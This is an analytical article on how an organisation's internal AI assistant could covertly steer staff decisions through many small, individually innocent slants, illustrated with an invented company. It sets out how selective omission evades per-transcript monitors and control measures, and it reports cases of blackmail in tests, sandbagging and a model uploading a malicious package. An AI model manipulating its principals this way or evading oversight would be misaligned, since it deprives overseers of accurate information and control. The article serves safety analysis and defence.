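# Diffuse manipulation of an organisation's staff by its internal AI assistant

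## What diffuse manipulation of staff means

Many companies now give their employees an AI model to summarise research, draft plans, write code and take notes. A model that an organisation's staff use for their work is an internal assistant. At companies that build AI models, it is sometimes a version that nobody outside can use. Diffuse manipulation is the covert steering of an organisation through its internal assistant. It consists of many small influences on many people, none suspicious alone, that together shift what the organisation researches, which policies it adopts or how safe it believes its products to be. AI safety researchers are interested in it mainly because of misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers and users did not intend. A person who had tampered with the assistant could also produce this pattern, and an accident of training could produce something that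 looks just like it.

### An invented company of 3,000 people

Suppose an AI company, Northmere, employs 3,000 people who all use one internal assistant. Northmere's safety department has to divide next year's staff and computing power between interpretability, the attempt to read a model's aims from its internal computations, and behavioural testing, which records what a model does in staged situations. The evidence for the two is about even. If 100 people asked for a comparison, a fair adviser would recommend behavioural testing to 50 of them, but Northmere's assistant would recommend it to 55.

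That consistent tilt towards one conclusion is a slant. The 50 is the baseline, the answers staff would have had without the slant. A nudge is the slant's effect on one person in one conversation.

A nudge might start in March, when a researcher asks the assistant for a two-page summary of the literature on behavioural testing and interpretability. The summary covers five papers on behavioural testing and four on interpretability. It gives a full sentence to a failed replication in interpretability, but only half a sentence to a comparable failure in behavioural testing. All the papers are real and every sentence about them is accurate, so a reviewer who checks the summary against them finds no errors. Dozens of papers are relevant, so any two-page summary must leave most of them out, and another careful author might well have picked the same nine.

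The researcher's team leader pastes the summary into a new conversation and asks for a draft plan for the next six months. The draft puts four people on behavioural testing and three on interpretability, on the grounds that behavioural testing will give usable results sooner. A reviewer would probably compare the plan with the summary, and it follows from the summary quite well. But the summary is already tilted, so this comparison is unlikely to reveal the tilt.

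The team meets to discuss the plan. Two people argue for more interpretability, and one of them gives a reason that nobody answers. The assistant's note records broad support for the plan and lists the objection under open questions for the autumn. A reviewer who reads only the note sees an ordinary summary, though one who also has a recording of the meeting might quibble with the word "broad". The head of the department, who attended none of the meetings, reads eleven such notes before setting the budget.

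The assistant can manipulate staff this way without remembering earlier conversations, as long as it leans the same way in each one. Not every nudge has to work. Most people at Northmere will ignore most of them, and how far the rest can move a joint decision depends on how evenly the staff were split beforehand and how many staff members the slant reaches.

### Manipulation, persuasion, error and bias

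*Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (2025), a risk analysis addressing AI companies, defines a manipulation attack as an attempt by a misaligned system to alter employees' decisions in ways that benefit the system and harm the employee or the company. This definition excludes cases where a person is responsible for the manipulation, and it does not by itself explain how manipulation differs from a good adviser's influence.

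Manipulation differs from open persuasion in that its aim is concealed. Northmere's assistant would be persuading openly if it told the researcher that behavioural testing looked more promising, gave its reasons and set out the best case against. The researcher could then discount the advice or argue with it. Manipulation works partly because the person doesn't know there is anything to discount. Manipulators can lie, flatter or frighten, but they can also choose which true statements to include and emphasise, which is safer when a slant has to go unnoticed through thousands of readings.

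A slant in the assistant's answers is manipulation only if there is an aim behind it. Honest errors have no consistent direction. If the assistant misreads a table of results, the mistake is as likely to favour interpretability as behavioural testing, and over many conversations such mistakes roughly cancel out. Mistakes that keep favouring the same side are a bias, even if each one is honest. An unintended bias can shift Northmere's budget, as manipulation can, but it has no aim.

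Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines the threat differently. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a model with wide access manipulating an organisation's systems or decision-making, for instance by altering the results of safety research. The definition includes self-evidently undesirable actions by the model, whether or not the model intended the added risk, but excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse. If a Northmere employee secretly rewrote the assistant's instructions, the case would probably fall outside this definition, although the effect on the budget would be the same.

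### Three sources of a slant

A misaligned model could have a motive for the slant at Northmere. If it can recognise staged situations, it can pass behavioural tests, but interpretability research might still expose it. Each researcher who moves from interpretability to behavioural testing therefore makes exposure a little less likely. The model would also have reason to keep the slant small, and perhaps to drop it wherever it judged that someone was checking.

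A person could be behind the slant instead. An internal assistant can receive standing instructions that its users never see, and an employee with access to them could add a line about preferring practical methods. An outsider could plant text in the training data. Anthropic has defences against such attacks but wrote that it cannot definitively rule them out. In these cases the motive is that of the person tampering, who may be a spy or a manager defending a budget.

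The preference for behavioural testing may also be unintended. Behavioural testing may have more published papers, written in a more confident tone. The people who rated answers during training may have liked concrete recommendations, which behavioural testing supplies more readily. Anthropic describes a general mechanism of this sort, which it calls proxy misalignment, in which each item in an unbalanced set of training data looks benign but the items together teach the model something unwanted. One of its examples is the difficulty of teaching a model when to refuse a request, which takes a balanced mix of refusals and compliance. The Northmere story has the same structure, with the cause spread over many harmless training examples and the effect over many harmless answers, so an inspector who checks examples or answers one at a time finds nothing.

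Anthropic expects proxy misalignment to be among the less severe kinds of misalignment, since it sees no reason why such behaviour should be coherent, strategic, covert or consistent across contexts. That is a fair argument about disasters that need planning, but it is weaker for a bias towards one research direction, which needs no plan and has to be consistent only in conversations that touch on the choice of direction.

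An analyst who has only the assistant's answers may be unable to tell which source produced them, yet each source needs a different remedy. If the model is misaligned, Northmere has to distrust everything else the model worked on, including any monitoring it helped to build. If someone tampered with the model's instructions or data, Northmere needs a security investigation, and the model may be fine once they are restored. If the slant is a by-product of training, Northmere needs better data and a frank message to staff, and looking for a culprit would only waste time and damage trust.

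### What a reviewer sees in one transcript

A transcript is the stored record of one conversation, or of one run of work by a model working alone. It includes the user's messages and attachments, the model's replies, any commands the model ran and their results, and sometimes the reasoning the model wrote before answering. It does not include the papers that a summary left out, the meeting where a plan was discussed, or the few hundred other conversations on the same subject that month. A single-conversation monitor is a person or program that judges each transcript on its own.

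People read very few transcripts. At Anthropic, an automated system flags about 100,000 a week for further review, and only the 50 or so with the highest priority go to human reviewers, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the company's internal figures.

The literature summary at Northmere is innocuous alone. Its transcript contains nothing incriminating for a reviewer to find, because a fair assistant would often have written the same text. This differs from well-hidden misconduct, such as a security hole that the assistant writes into a program and disguises as a slip in an obscure function. In that case the evidence is in the transcript, and a cleverer reviewer, or the same reviewer with another day, would find it.

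Suppose the probability that a transcript ends by recommending behavioural testing is 0.55 if the assistant has the slant and 0.50 if it does not. That ending is then 1.1 times as likely with the slant as without it, so a reviewer who began with a 1% suspicion should finish with one of about 1.1%. If the recommendation is all that the slant changes, reading the transcript more skilfully cannot improve on this. Across 1,000 transcripts, however, the slant would produce about 550 recommendations instead of 500. An analyst might detect that difference if someone knew the baseline was 500. In a real organisation nobody would know the baseline so precisely, because the evidence changes from month to month and different people ask different questions.

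The boundary between the two properties can be unclear. If the model's written reasoning mentions the aim, the slant is only hidden, and a good reader can catch it. A bigger slant also leaves more evidence in each transcript. If the assistant recommended behavioural testing 90 times in 100, the ratio would be 1.8 instead of 1.1.

### How much work already passes through AI models

The most detailed public figures on internal use come from Anthropic. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that, as of May 2026, Claude had written more than 80% of the code being merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of lines merged into production that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. The company considers it conservative because the attribution has gaps and the remaining lines include auto-generated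 material that no human typed. Anthropic's leaders have publicly estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experimental code. In October 2026 the French trade publication LeMagIT also gave 90% in the headline of its report on the company's stock-market filing, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*.

Individual engineers give higher figures. Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny of Anthropic, who wrote in January that Claude had produced all of his code for more than two months and that the share across the company was "pretty much 100%". The company-wide figure is one engineer's impression and isn't comparable to a count of lines.

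The estimate for research is less certain than the one for code. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced regular measures in September 2026, including the share of AI research and development that AI performs. Claude "led" 26% of that work in August and collaborated on more than 90%, but did none of it fully autonomously, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, a Reuters story. About 30,000 AI agents, copies of a model that carry out tasks by themselves, were working on the company's main internal platform at any one time.

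IT之家 described how Anthropic arrived at the 26%. The company drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then studied how people and AI carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model graded how automated they were. It used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from AL0, no AI involvement, to AL5, no human involvement. At AL4 the AI does most of the work from a high-level instruction and people only supervise. Because Claude models produced this estimate of how much Claude does, the company's picture of its own work now comes partly from the assistant. This is a small example of the dependence at issue, though not a reason to think the number is wrong.

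The nonprofit METR, an outside evaluator, had access to Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff between August and October 2026. According to Globaia's summary of the findings, METR thought Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised the evaluators. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speedup, mainly by helping researchers. Outsiders cannot fully retrace the reasoning because, according to a notice in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative.

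None of these numbers, including those for merged code, measures how many decisions rest on an assistant's summaries, drafts or advice, which is what matters for a slant. Favaro and Clark wrote that people at Anthropic still have the advantage in choosing which problems matter and which results to trust. A slant like Northmere's would act on those judgements.

There are signs that staff have reason to take advice on them, too. Anthropic collected 129 moments from early 2026 at which a researcher working with Claude had taken a wrong turn, and showed various Claude models the work up to that point. A Claude judge that could see how the session ended preferred Mythos Preview's proposed next step to the human's in 64% of cases. The sample favours the models by design, and on 127 other moments, where the human had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the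 time. Still, a researcher who is stuck has a decent reason to ask the assistant, and may ask colleagues less often as a result. One Anthropic employee recalled the small favours that people used to do for each other, and called each request that now goes to Claude "a lost bid for human collaboration". This matters at Northmere because a colleague who is fond of interpretability is one of the few things that would correct the slant.

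Some models in internal use have never been released to the public. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* described a risk report in which Anthropic disclosed that it uses a model heavily internally for coding, agentic work and generating data, and has no plans to release it. Nobody outside the company can ask that model the same question a thousand times and count how often it gives each answer.

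### No confirmed case

As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly confirmed a case of diffuse manipulation of a company's staff by its AI assistant, at Anthropic or anywhere else. The lack of confirmed cases is weaker evidence that none has happened than it would be for theft or sabotage, because a company that read its transcripts one at a time could have a slanted assistant and never confirm it.

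Anthropic believes that its models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the predecessor of Mythos Preview, could not reliably hide coherent misaligned goals across a high volume of use. If any of them had pursued such goals, the company would expect to have seen warning signs, and it reported none. This is a good reason to doubt a deliberate slant, which a model would have to hide across thousands of conversations, but it hardly applies to a slant that is a by-product of training, which the model would not be trying to hide. Anthropic also granted that a model could in principle act only in ways that stay unnoticed for many months, though it considered this very unlikely for Opus 4.6 and weaker models. It gave the argument from past experience less weight for Mythos Preview, because the jump in capability was larger than between earlier releases. In the later risk report that Axios covered, the company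 raised its estimate of the risk of misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

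## Threat analyses of manipulation inside AI companies

No case has been confirmed of an AI model manipulating the staff of the company that built it, so the argument that one might do so rests on reasoning about motive, ability and opportunity. The fullest version of this argument is *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI*, which Rishane Dassanayake and colleagues published in July 2025. They argue that a misaligned model in internal use would probably try to manipulate employees, that it would probably succeed unless the company had built specific defences, and that success could do severe harm. Most of the attacks they consider need only one copy of a model working on one employee, so some of their analysis does not apply to Northmere.

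### Motive, ability and harm

Almost any goal that a model might acquire by accident is easier to pursue without monitoring and restrictions, so a misaligned model would have a reason to weaken them. Employees decide what the model may access, and many talk to it every day, so Dassanayake and colleagues conclude that manipulating employees would be an obvious method. As evidence that models will use it, they cite tests in which Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios where it faced replacement. They also cite an experiment in which models trained to win users' approval learned to manipulate vulnerable users while behaving properly with everyone else.

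The blackmail figure is weaker evidence for a slant than it looks. The scenarios were staged, and anyone who read the transcripts would recognise the blackmail. Anthropic has since attributed the behaviour to patterns that the model learned in pretraining, its initial training on a huge body of text, and that later training failed to suppress. On that account, the scenarios triggered a pattern the model already had, which is quite different from pursuing one aim across thousands of ordinary conversations. The experiment on approval is more relevant, because the training unintentionally rewarded manipulation and the models were selective about when they used it.

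The case that manipulation would succeed relies partly on experiments in which models argued with one stranger at a time and did about as well as people, or better. It also relies on conditions in the workplace, where a model can work on many employees at once without tiring. It can use competition as an excuse for skipping precautions, and the work is so technical that staff often can't check a claim outside their own speciality. Research on controlling AI models had also concentrated on sabotaged code, leaving conversations with staff largely undefended.

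Dassanayake and colleagues thought the models of 2025 probably couldn't carry out advanced manipulation, and wrote that nobody had tested whether a model could pursue a misaligned goal by manipulating people in a realistic setting. Models have improved a great deal since. Employees know their subject better than strangers in an experiment do, which makes them harder to manipulate, but they may also have months of experience of the assistant being right, which makes them easier to manipulate. Persuasive skill may hardly matter for a slant, though, as at Northmere, where the assistant only had to choose nine papers.

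Manipulation could cause harm in two ways. A manipulated employee might copy the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to an outside server where the company couldn't control them. Or sustained influence might make a company less cautious, until rigorous testing looked excessive and promising safety research fell out of favour. Diffuse manipulation would work in the second way, but even the gradual example in the analysis includes an incriminating conversation. In it, a model earns trust through good safety research, asks for wider access and responds to a researcher's hesitation with "doesn't my track record demonstrate good faith?" A model that only slants its answers doesn't have to ask for anything. It also gains less, since a smaller interpretability budget makes exposure less likely but doesn't free the model from any restriction.

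### Which kinds of manipulation can be spread thinly

Dassanayake and colleagues divide manipulation into three types, each with two subtypes. Incentivisation changes what a person stands to gain or lose, persuasion changes beliefs or values through argument and rhetoric, and deception creates a false belief. The taxonomy doesn't sort the subtypes by how thinly a model could spread them across a workforce, but most are easy to classify this way.

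| Subtype | How it works | Could a model spread it thinly? |
|---|---|---|
| Inducement (incentivisation) | Offers a reward | No. One employee who reports the offer exposes it |
| Coercion (incentivisation) | Threatens harm, as in blackmail | No. It also needs something to hold over each person |
| Rational persuasion | Gives reasons that look valid | Yes. Good advice has the same form |
| Non-rational persuasion | Exploits social, emotional or cognitive biases | Partly. Order and emphasis pass as style, but heavy flattery doesn't |
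| Explicit deception | States something false | Poorly. Each falsehood is an error that someone can check |
| Implicit deception | Leaves out contrary evidence | Yes. Every summary leaves things out |

Blackmail doesn't work when spread thinly across many people, because a model that made very slight threats to 3,000 people would either frighten nobody or quickly draw a complaint. Omission works even when each instance is small. The literature summary at Northmere combines it with rational persuasion, giving sound reasons but leaving out information that the reader can't tell is missing.

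The subtypes that spread well would also be the hardest for a single-conversation monitor to catch. Dassanayake and colleagues expect a monitor to do best against offers and threats, which a model usually has to state. They expect appeals to bias to be harder to flag. Rational persuasion should be harder still, because a company wants clear and well-organised reasoning from its assistant, though a monitor might detect one-sidedness or excessive confidence. Implicit deception leaves information out, which a monitor can rarely detect unless it already has that information. These are expectations rather than test results, but they fit how each technique works.

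### The safety case and its gaps

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a deployment is acceptably safe. For example, it might start from the claim that a model has at most a one-in-a-million chance per year of smuggling out its own weights, then divide that claim into branches, one for each way it could fail. Dassanayake and colleagues want manipulation to have its own branch, alongside hacking, and describe three lines of argument that could support it.

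An inability argument is the claim that the model couldn't manipulate staff even if it tried. In one proposed test, a participant does a realistic work task with an AI model that has a secret task of its own. The model succeeds if it gets the participant to take a definite step, such as handing over a password. A company might require 99% confidence that the model succeeds in fewer than one attempt in 1,000. The step must have real consequences or at least seem suspicious, since otherwise the participant might take it without being manipulated. This makes the test easy to score but nearly irrelevant to a slant, which doesn't require anyone to do anything suspicious, so Northmere's assistant could fail every attempt and still skew the budget.

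The indirect version of the argument is that the model lacks some ability that manipulation requires, such as understanding its own situation, planning ahead or working out what other people believe. But a model can slant its answers unintentionally without any of these abilities. To do so deliberately, it must recognise which answer suits its goal, but any model that can write a fair literature summary can also write a slanted one.

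A control argument is that safeguards would stop the model from manipulating people even if it were able and willing to. To support this claim, a red team (staff who play the attacker) trains a substitute model to manipulate people and measures how often the safeguards catch it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model wouldn't try. The evidence might include results from honeypots (staged opportunities to misbehave) and training records that show manipulation becoming rarer. Dassanayake and colleagues consider such evidence insufficient for highly capable models, because a model that recognises a test can behave well until the test is over.

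Anthropic's first attempt at a safety case for misalignment took six months and information from hundreds of people, according to a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. The traditional division into capability, alignment and control proved inadequate for current models, which could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them. This leaves little support for an argument that the models are safe because they are unable to cause harm.

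Other threat analyses differ on whether to include the steering of staff by AI. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) compared an example safety case, for a company called RobotCorp, with guidance on insider risk from the National Protective Security Authority. The researchers were surprised that the example left out malign influence by AI over employees, and they also came to doubt that an inability argument alone could be enough for a safety case. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, deliberately left such influence out of *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026). It mapped only the routes that an AI system can execute without human involvement, which would exclude the Northmere case because a department head signs the slanted budget.

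Google DeepMind does include this kind of manipulation in its threat analysis. In *GDM AI Control Roadmap*, Phuong, Jenner and colleagues (2026) list "decision sabotage" among the threats from internal models, meaning that a model skews a decision by tampering with experiments or misrepresenting evidence. They note that it could target one important decision or be more diffuse, for example by shifting a company's culture over time. Their entry on sabotage of safety research includes misleading staff about which techniques are promising, which is almost exactly what happens at Northmere. They know of no natural example of an AI coherently pursuing any of these goals. The roadmap also treats every human employee as trusted. That simplification is reasonable for theft or hacking, but an honest employee can repeat a model's slanted summary, and the defences would then treat it as coming from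 a trusted source.

### Asking the staff

Several of the defences in *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* act on one conversation at a time. A second model could rewrite the assistant's messages to remove rhetoric, or delete personal details from the assistant's memory so that it couldn't tailor its appeals. Neither would correct the Northmere summary, which is slanted by its choice of papers and uses no personal details. A second model could also challenge the assistant's claims before they reached an employee. That might help if the second model searched the literature itself and checked for omissions, but another copy of the same model would probably have the same slant.

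To detect shifts in attitude across many employees, Dassanayake and colleagues suggest that a company collect anonymised feedback from the whole organisation and interview individual employees. They give the idea a single sentence, but it deserves more attention because the company would be looking for the effect in its staff, where many small nudges would add up.

Northmere could ask its safety staff every quarter which of the two research directions deserves more money, how sure they are and what persuaded them. The questions should be about research, since people can't report a nudge they didn't notice. Anonymity would help them admit that an opinion came from the assistant. The company could then compare teams that use the assistant heavily with teams that hardly use it. A strong new result should change minds in both groups, whereas a slant in the assistant should mostly affect the heavy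 users, although the two groups may have differed to begin with. Interviews could trace where opinions came from. If eight people give the same reason for doubting interpretability and none of them can name a paper that supports it, the source of that reason is worth investigating. Someone other than the assistant should write up the answers.

A survey would probably miss a small slant. With 400 respondents, the margin of error on an even split is nearly five percentage points either way, which is the size of the whole slant in the assistant's answers, and staff opinion would presumably move less than the answers do. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that a survey on model use, which Anthropic had cited in a risk report, provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting people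 to give well-calibrated answers. A staff survey is therefore better for finding a large shift, or suggesting where to look, than for ruling out a slant.

### Whether copies of a model need to communicate

Dassanayake and colleagues briefly consider many copies of a model nudging staff in the same direction, and say that the copies would have to coordinate. The copies could pass hidden messages, or each could arrive at the same strategy independently, which was beyond the models of the time.

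Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview explains why the model would risk exposure by spreading a complicated plan among its copies. The plan has to travel as text, in code, internal messages or posts that users make on the model's behalf. Automated monitors or employees see those channels, and the model showed no sign of encoding its reasoning so that they couldn't read it. If a large piece of incriminating text reached hundreds of copies over a few days, somebody would probably come across it. An early attempt might also fail and reveal the plan.

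This is a good argument against a conspiracy, but copies of a model can share a slant without communicating, because they have the same weights and therefore the same tendencies from training.

A calculation in a footnote to Anthropic's report illustrates the difference. Suppose a model has *n* good opportunities for an attack, each in a separate conversation, and its plan succeeds only if exactly one attack takes place. If the copies of the model can't communicate, the best strategy is for each to attack with probability 1/*n*. The plan then succeeds with probability (1 − 1/*n*)^(*n*−1), which is 44% for three opportunities and falls towards 37% as *n* grows.

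Nudges don't have this problem. Over 1,000 separate conversations, the slanted assistant makes about 550 recommendations, with a standard deviation of only about 16, so even if nobody keeps count, its total will almost never fall below a fair assistant's average.

A deliberate slant requires each copy to work out which answer serves the shared goal. That may be easy when the choice is between more and less interpretability research, and hard when it is between two interpretability projects. Copies of a model can converge on an obvious choice without instructions. *More than Independent* (Tan, Olhava et al., 2026) found that copies often picked the same page of a shared wiki for exchanging forbidden quiz answers, because the same titles stood out to them. On less obvious questions, copies that couldn't confer might push in different directions and cancel each other out. Communication would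 also let them learn when a budget meeting was due, or stop when auditors arrived. Phuong and colleagues suggest that threats spread over time could be harder to carry out, because they need more coordination, but also harder to detect.

*Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*, from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, adds a case between a plan and a fixed disposition. A model may continue a pattern it finds in shared code or documents, and so pass it on to the next copy without planning anything. Redwood's example of spread during use is xAI's Grok, which for a period often called itself MechaHitler on X. A Northmere assistant that reads last month's slanted summaries as background could drift in the same way. Redwood largely accepts Anthropic's argument for current models, which aren't yet good enough at long, stealthy plans. But it expects that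 protection to disappear soon, as models become more capable and companies let them retain more from one task to the next.

The threat in Anthropic's report closest to diffuse manipulation of staff is diffuse sandbagging, deliberate underperformance spread over many tasks so that it resembles ordinary error. Anthropic doesn't rely on the difficulty of coordination here, and grants that each act could be very simple, such as taking an easy opportunity to appear incompetent. Its confidence comes mainly from the model's apparent lack of motive and from staff checks on the model's work.

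### The sceptical case

Staff checks are the more concrete of Anthropic's two reasons. As of April 2026, Anthropic did not rely on Claude for any critical part of its research without human review of the work and validation of important results. It thought selective sandbagging was unlikely to produce a fundamentally wrong overall conclusion in a project that was at least one employee's main priority, or to make an experiment in such a project take more than four times as long to implement correctly. Even a fourfold delay would be a serious loss. A slant like Northmere's would also take effect earlier, by influencing which projects become anyone's main priority.

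Still, employees can check summaries by reading the papers themselves, arguing with colleagues and talking to people at other companies. They also run experiments, and if behavioural tests kept giving useless results, a favourable summary wouldn't convince employees of their value for long. This correction should work well where results come quickly. It is weaker for a choice between long research programmes, because nobody finds out what the rejected one would have discovered, and weaker still if the colleagues who might object have all consulted the same assistant.

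In the Apollo Research report *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) found that humans still set the higher-level direction of research and control consequential go/no-go decisions. They also found that human review is shrinking, with people examining less than 0.01% of what internal agents do. That percentage mostly reflects how many cases automated monitors pass on to people, so it is weak evidence of how often researchers rerun experiments. Their warning that the volume of AI output pushes reviewers towards rubber-stamping is more relevant, because a slant in that output could get through even when humans formally make every decision.

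There is little evidence that models have a motive for this kind of manipulation. Phuong and colleagues describe current models as neither strategic nor egregiously misaligned, and Redwood thinks consistent adversarial misalignment is quite unlikely at present. When Anthropic investigated a series of cybersecurity incidents involving its models, it found two recurring faults: biased reasoning, in which Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was operating on the real internet, and recklessness in the narrow pursuit of a task. In the incident that worried the company most, Claude Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software. This is alarming, but a model that will do almost anything to finish its current task would not necessarily spend months shaping a research budget.

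Anthropic also argues that the more harm sandbagging does, the more likely it is to be detected. Rare, minor underperformance might escape notice but wouldn't achieve much, while frequent and severe underperformance would be obvious to researchers who pay close attention to the quality of Claude's work. This seems right for bad work, but it is less reassuring about slanted answers, because each answer can be good work, so a researcher who watches for a drop in quality may never see one.

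An unintended slant is probably more likely than a deliberate one, since it requires no goal, secrecy or judgement about which questions matter. It can still do damage. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people can lose control when their own ability to make decisions declines, for instance because their skills weaken after long use of AI, even if no AI gains control of anything. Doubting that models scheme is therefore no particular reason to be relaxed about Northmere's budget. But where an unintended slant appears depends on the training data, so it may affect only a trivial question or even favour more oversight. A misaligned model would target the questions that determine whether anyone catches it, so deliberate slants could be much rarer and still account for a good share of the danger.

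## How small shifts in individual choices change a group decision

The threat analyses assume that many nudges add up, but their combined effect on an organisation depends on how it turns individual opinions into decisions. A simple voting model quantifies this effect. The calculation is the same whether the assistant's slant is deliberate or an accident of training.

### A vote between two equal options

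Suppose Northmere's staff vote on whether next year's money should go to behavioural testing or interpretability. The options are equally good, nobody influences anybody else, and the majority wins. Each person has a 50% chance of choosing behavioural testing without the assistant's slant and a 52% chance with it. The slant would have this effect if the assistant recommended behavioural testing in 55 conversations out of 100, and staff adopted its recommendation 40% of the time (an illustrative figure) and were otherwise equally likely to choose either option, since 0.4 × 0.55 + 0.6 × 0.50 = 0.52.

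In a panel of nine, behavioural testing needs at least five votes to win. The probability that it gets exactly *k* votes is C(9, *k*) × 0.52^*k* × 0.48^(9−*k*), where C(9, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people out of nine. For five, six, seven, eight and nine votes, the probabilities are 25.4%, 18.4%, 8.5%, 2.3% and 0.3%, so behavioural testing wins 54.9% of the time. The same calculation gives 66% for a body of 101 people and 90% for a body of 1,001.

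Group size matters because the effect of the slant grows faster than the effect of chance. In a body of *n* people, the slant adds 0.02*n* votes on average, while chance varies the count with a standard deviation of about half the square root of *n*. With nine people, the slant adds about a fifth of a vote and chance typically moves the count by 1.5. With 1,001 people, the slant adds about 20 votes and chance typically moves the count by about 16. The two effects are equal at 625 people.

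Independent errors largely cancel out in a big group, but a slant from the assistant pushes everyone the same way. Adding people therefore reduces the random error that would have hidden the slant, but not the slant itself.

The French mathematician Condorcet published the underlying result in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives its modern form: if an odd number of voters choose independently, each with the same probability, above one half, of choosing the correct option, then the probability that the majority is correct rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty. People usually cite the theorem in favour of large juries and democracy, but its proof requires only that each independent voter picks a particular option more than half the time. The result therefore holds equally when voters favour that option only because of a slant.

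The result of such a vote wouldn't look strange. A typical count in the large body would be 521 to 480, and a fair body would give behavioural testing at least 521 votes about one time in ten.

Majority rule amplifies small shifts in individual choices by turning a narrow lead into a complete win. If Northmere split its budget in proportion to what staff wanted, behavioural testing would get about 52% of the money. A larger staff would make that share more predictable but no bigger.

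### Staff who influence each other

Colleagues talk, which makes their votes correlated: knowing how one person voted helps to predict how another did. A correlated group is worth fewer independent voters than it has members. For *k* voters with an average correlation of *r* between pairs, a standard formula puts the number at *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to panels of AI models, but it works for people too. If that number replaces the size of the group in the voting model, behavioural testing wins about this often:

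| People voting | Independent votes | Correlation of 0.01 | Correlation of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 55% | 55% | 54% |
| 101 | 66% | 61% | 55% |
| 1,001 | 90% | 65% | 55% |

Even a weak correlation between votes removes most of the slant's effect in a large group. At a correlation of 0.1, the 1,001 people are equivalent to about ten independent voters. Shared influences then typically shift everyone's probability by about 16 percentage points, in a direction that varies from one decision to the next, so a two-point slant is small by comparison. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) cites 0.1 to 0.3 as the typical range for correlations between human forecasters' errors. Northmere's researchers read the same papers and talk to each other daily, so they could easily be in that range, which would make the 90% figure badly misleading.

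Copying is enough to produce such correlations. Braha and de Aguiar (2026), in *Majority Correctness in Social Networks*, modelled voters who keep revising their choice by copying either a random colleague or a source whose choice never changes. Suppose 1,001 voters copied colleagues 91% of the time and sources the other 9%, and the sources favoured behavioural testing by 52 to 48. The model would then give a correlation of 0.01. Majorities in the model chose the option more sources favoured more often than a single voter did, but less often than if voters had copied only the sources. The correlation was stronger in networks where many people copied the same few well-connected colleagues. If voters sometimes did the opposite of what they heard, the favoured option's advantage disappeared as the group grew.

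The order of speaking can have a similar effect. Suppose people at a meeting speak in turn, each favouring behavioural testing with probability 0.52, until one option is two speakers ahead and everyone left to speak supports it. Behavioural testing then wins with probability 0.52² / (0.52² + 0.48²), or 54%, however large the meeting. The slant barely changes the odds, but the minutes will record near-unanimous support for a choice that was almost a coin toss, which makes the decision harder to reopen.

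### Shared documents and single decision-makers

Even in a secret ballot, where votes can't affect each other, votes aren't independent if the voters have seen the same evidence. Suppose all of Northmere's voters read one summary written by the assistant instead of consulting it separately. The summary has a 55% chance of favouring behavioural testing, and each reader follows it 40% of the time and otherwise is equally likely to choose either option. Each person still has a 52% chance overall of choosing behavioural testing, but that chance is 70% if the summary favours it and 30% if the summary favours interpretability. In a group of 101 or more, the option the summary favours almost always wins, so behavioural testing wins about 55% of the time, compared with 90% when 1,001 people have separate conversations.

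Karge (2026) showed in *Bridging Dependence* that if everyone copies one source with probability π, and the source is as reliable as they are, the correlation between any two votes is π². If people copy 40% of the time, the correlation is 0.16, and a group of 1,001 is equivalent to about six independent voters.

A shared document reduces the effect of a small, random slant, but it helps a model that can choose when to slant its output. If the assistant made sure that this one summary favoured behavioural testing, that option would win 90% of the time in a panel of nine and almost always in a body of 101. A shared summary also makes the defenders' job easier, because a company can have two people independently research and rewrite a single document that everyone will read.

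The slant has the least effect when one manager decides alone. It raises the chance that the manager chooses behavioural testing from 50% to 52%, or to 55% if the manager always does what the assistant recommends. But few managers decide on the basis of one conversation. Northmere's head of department reads eleven notes that the assistant wrote. If each note independently had a 55% chance of favouring behavioural testing and the head went with the majority of them, behavioural testing would win 63% of the time. Following the majority of the notes would amplify the slant in the same way as a committee vote, so replacing a committee with one manager would remove less of the amplification than it seems to.

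### Clear choices and wary staff

A slant matters less when one option is clearly ahead. Suppose 60% of staff would choose interpretability without the slant and 58% with it. The chance that interpretability wins falls from 73% to 69% in a panel of nine, and from 98% to 95% in a body of 101. In a body of 1,001, it remains a near certainty. A small slant has a large effect on a large group's decision only when the group is almost evenly split. If the slant raised support for behavioural testing from 49% to 51%, its chance of winning among 1,001 independent voters would rise from 26% to 74%.

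Even when staff are evenly split, a slant can decide a question where a wrong answer matters a lot. Staff may be split because nobody knows the answer, as is often the case with questions about the safety of new AI systems, and one research programme may still turn out to be far better than the other.

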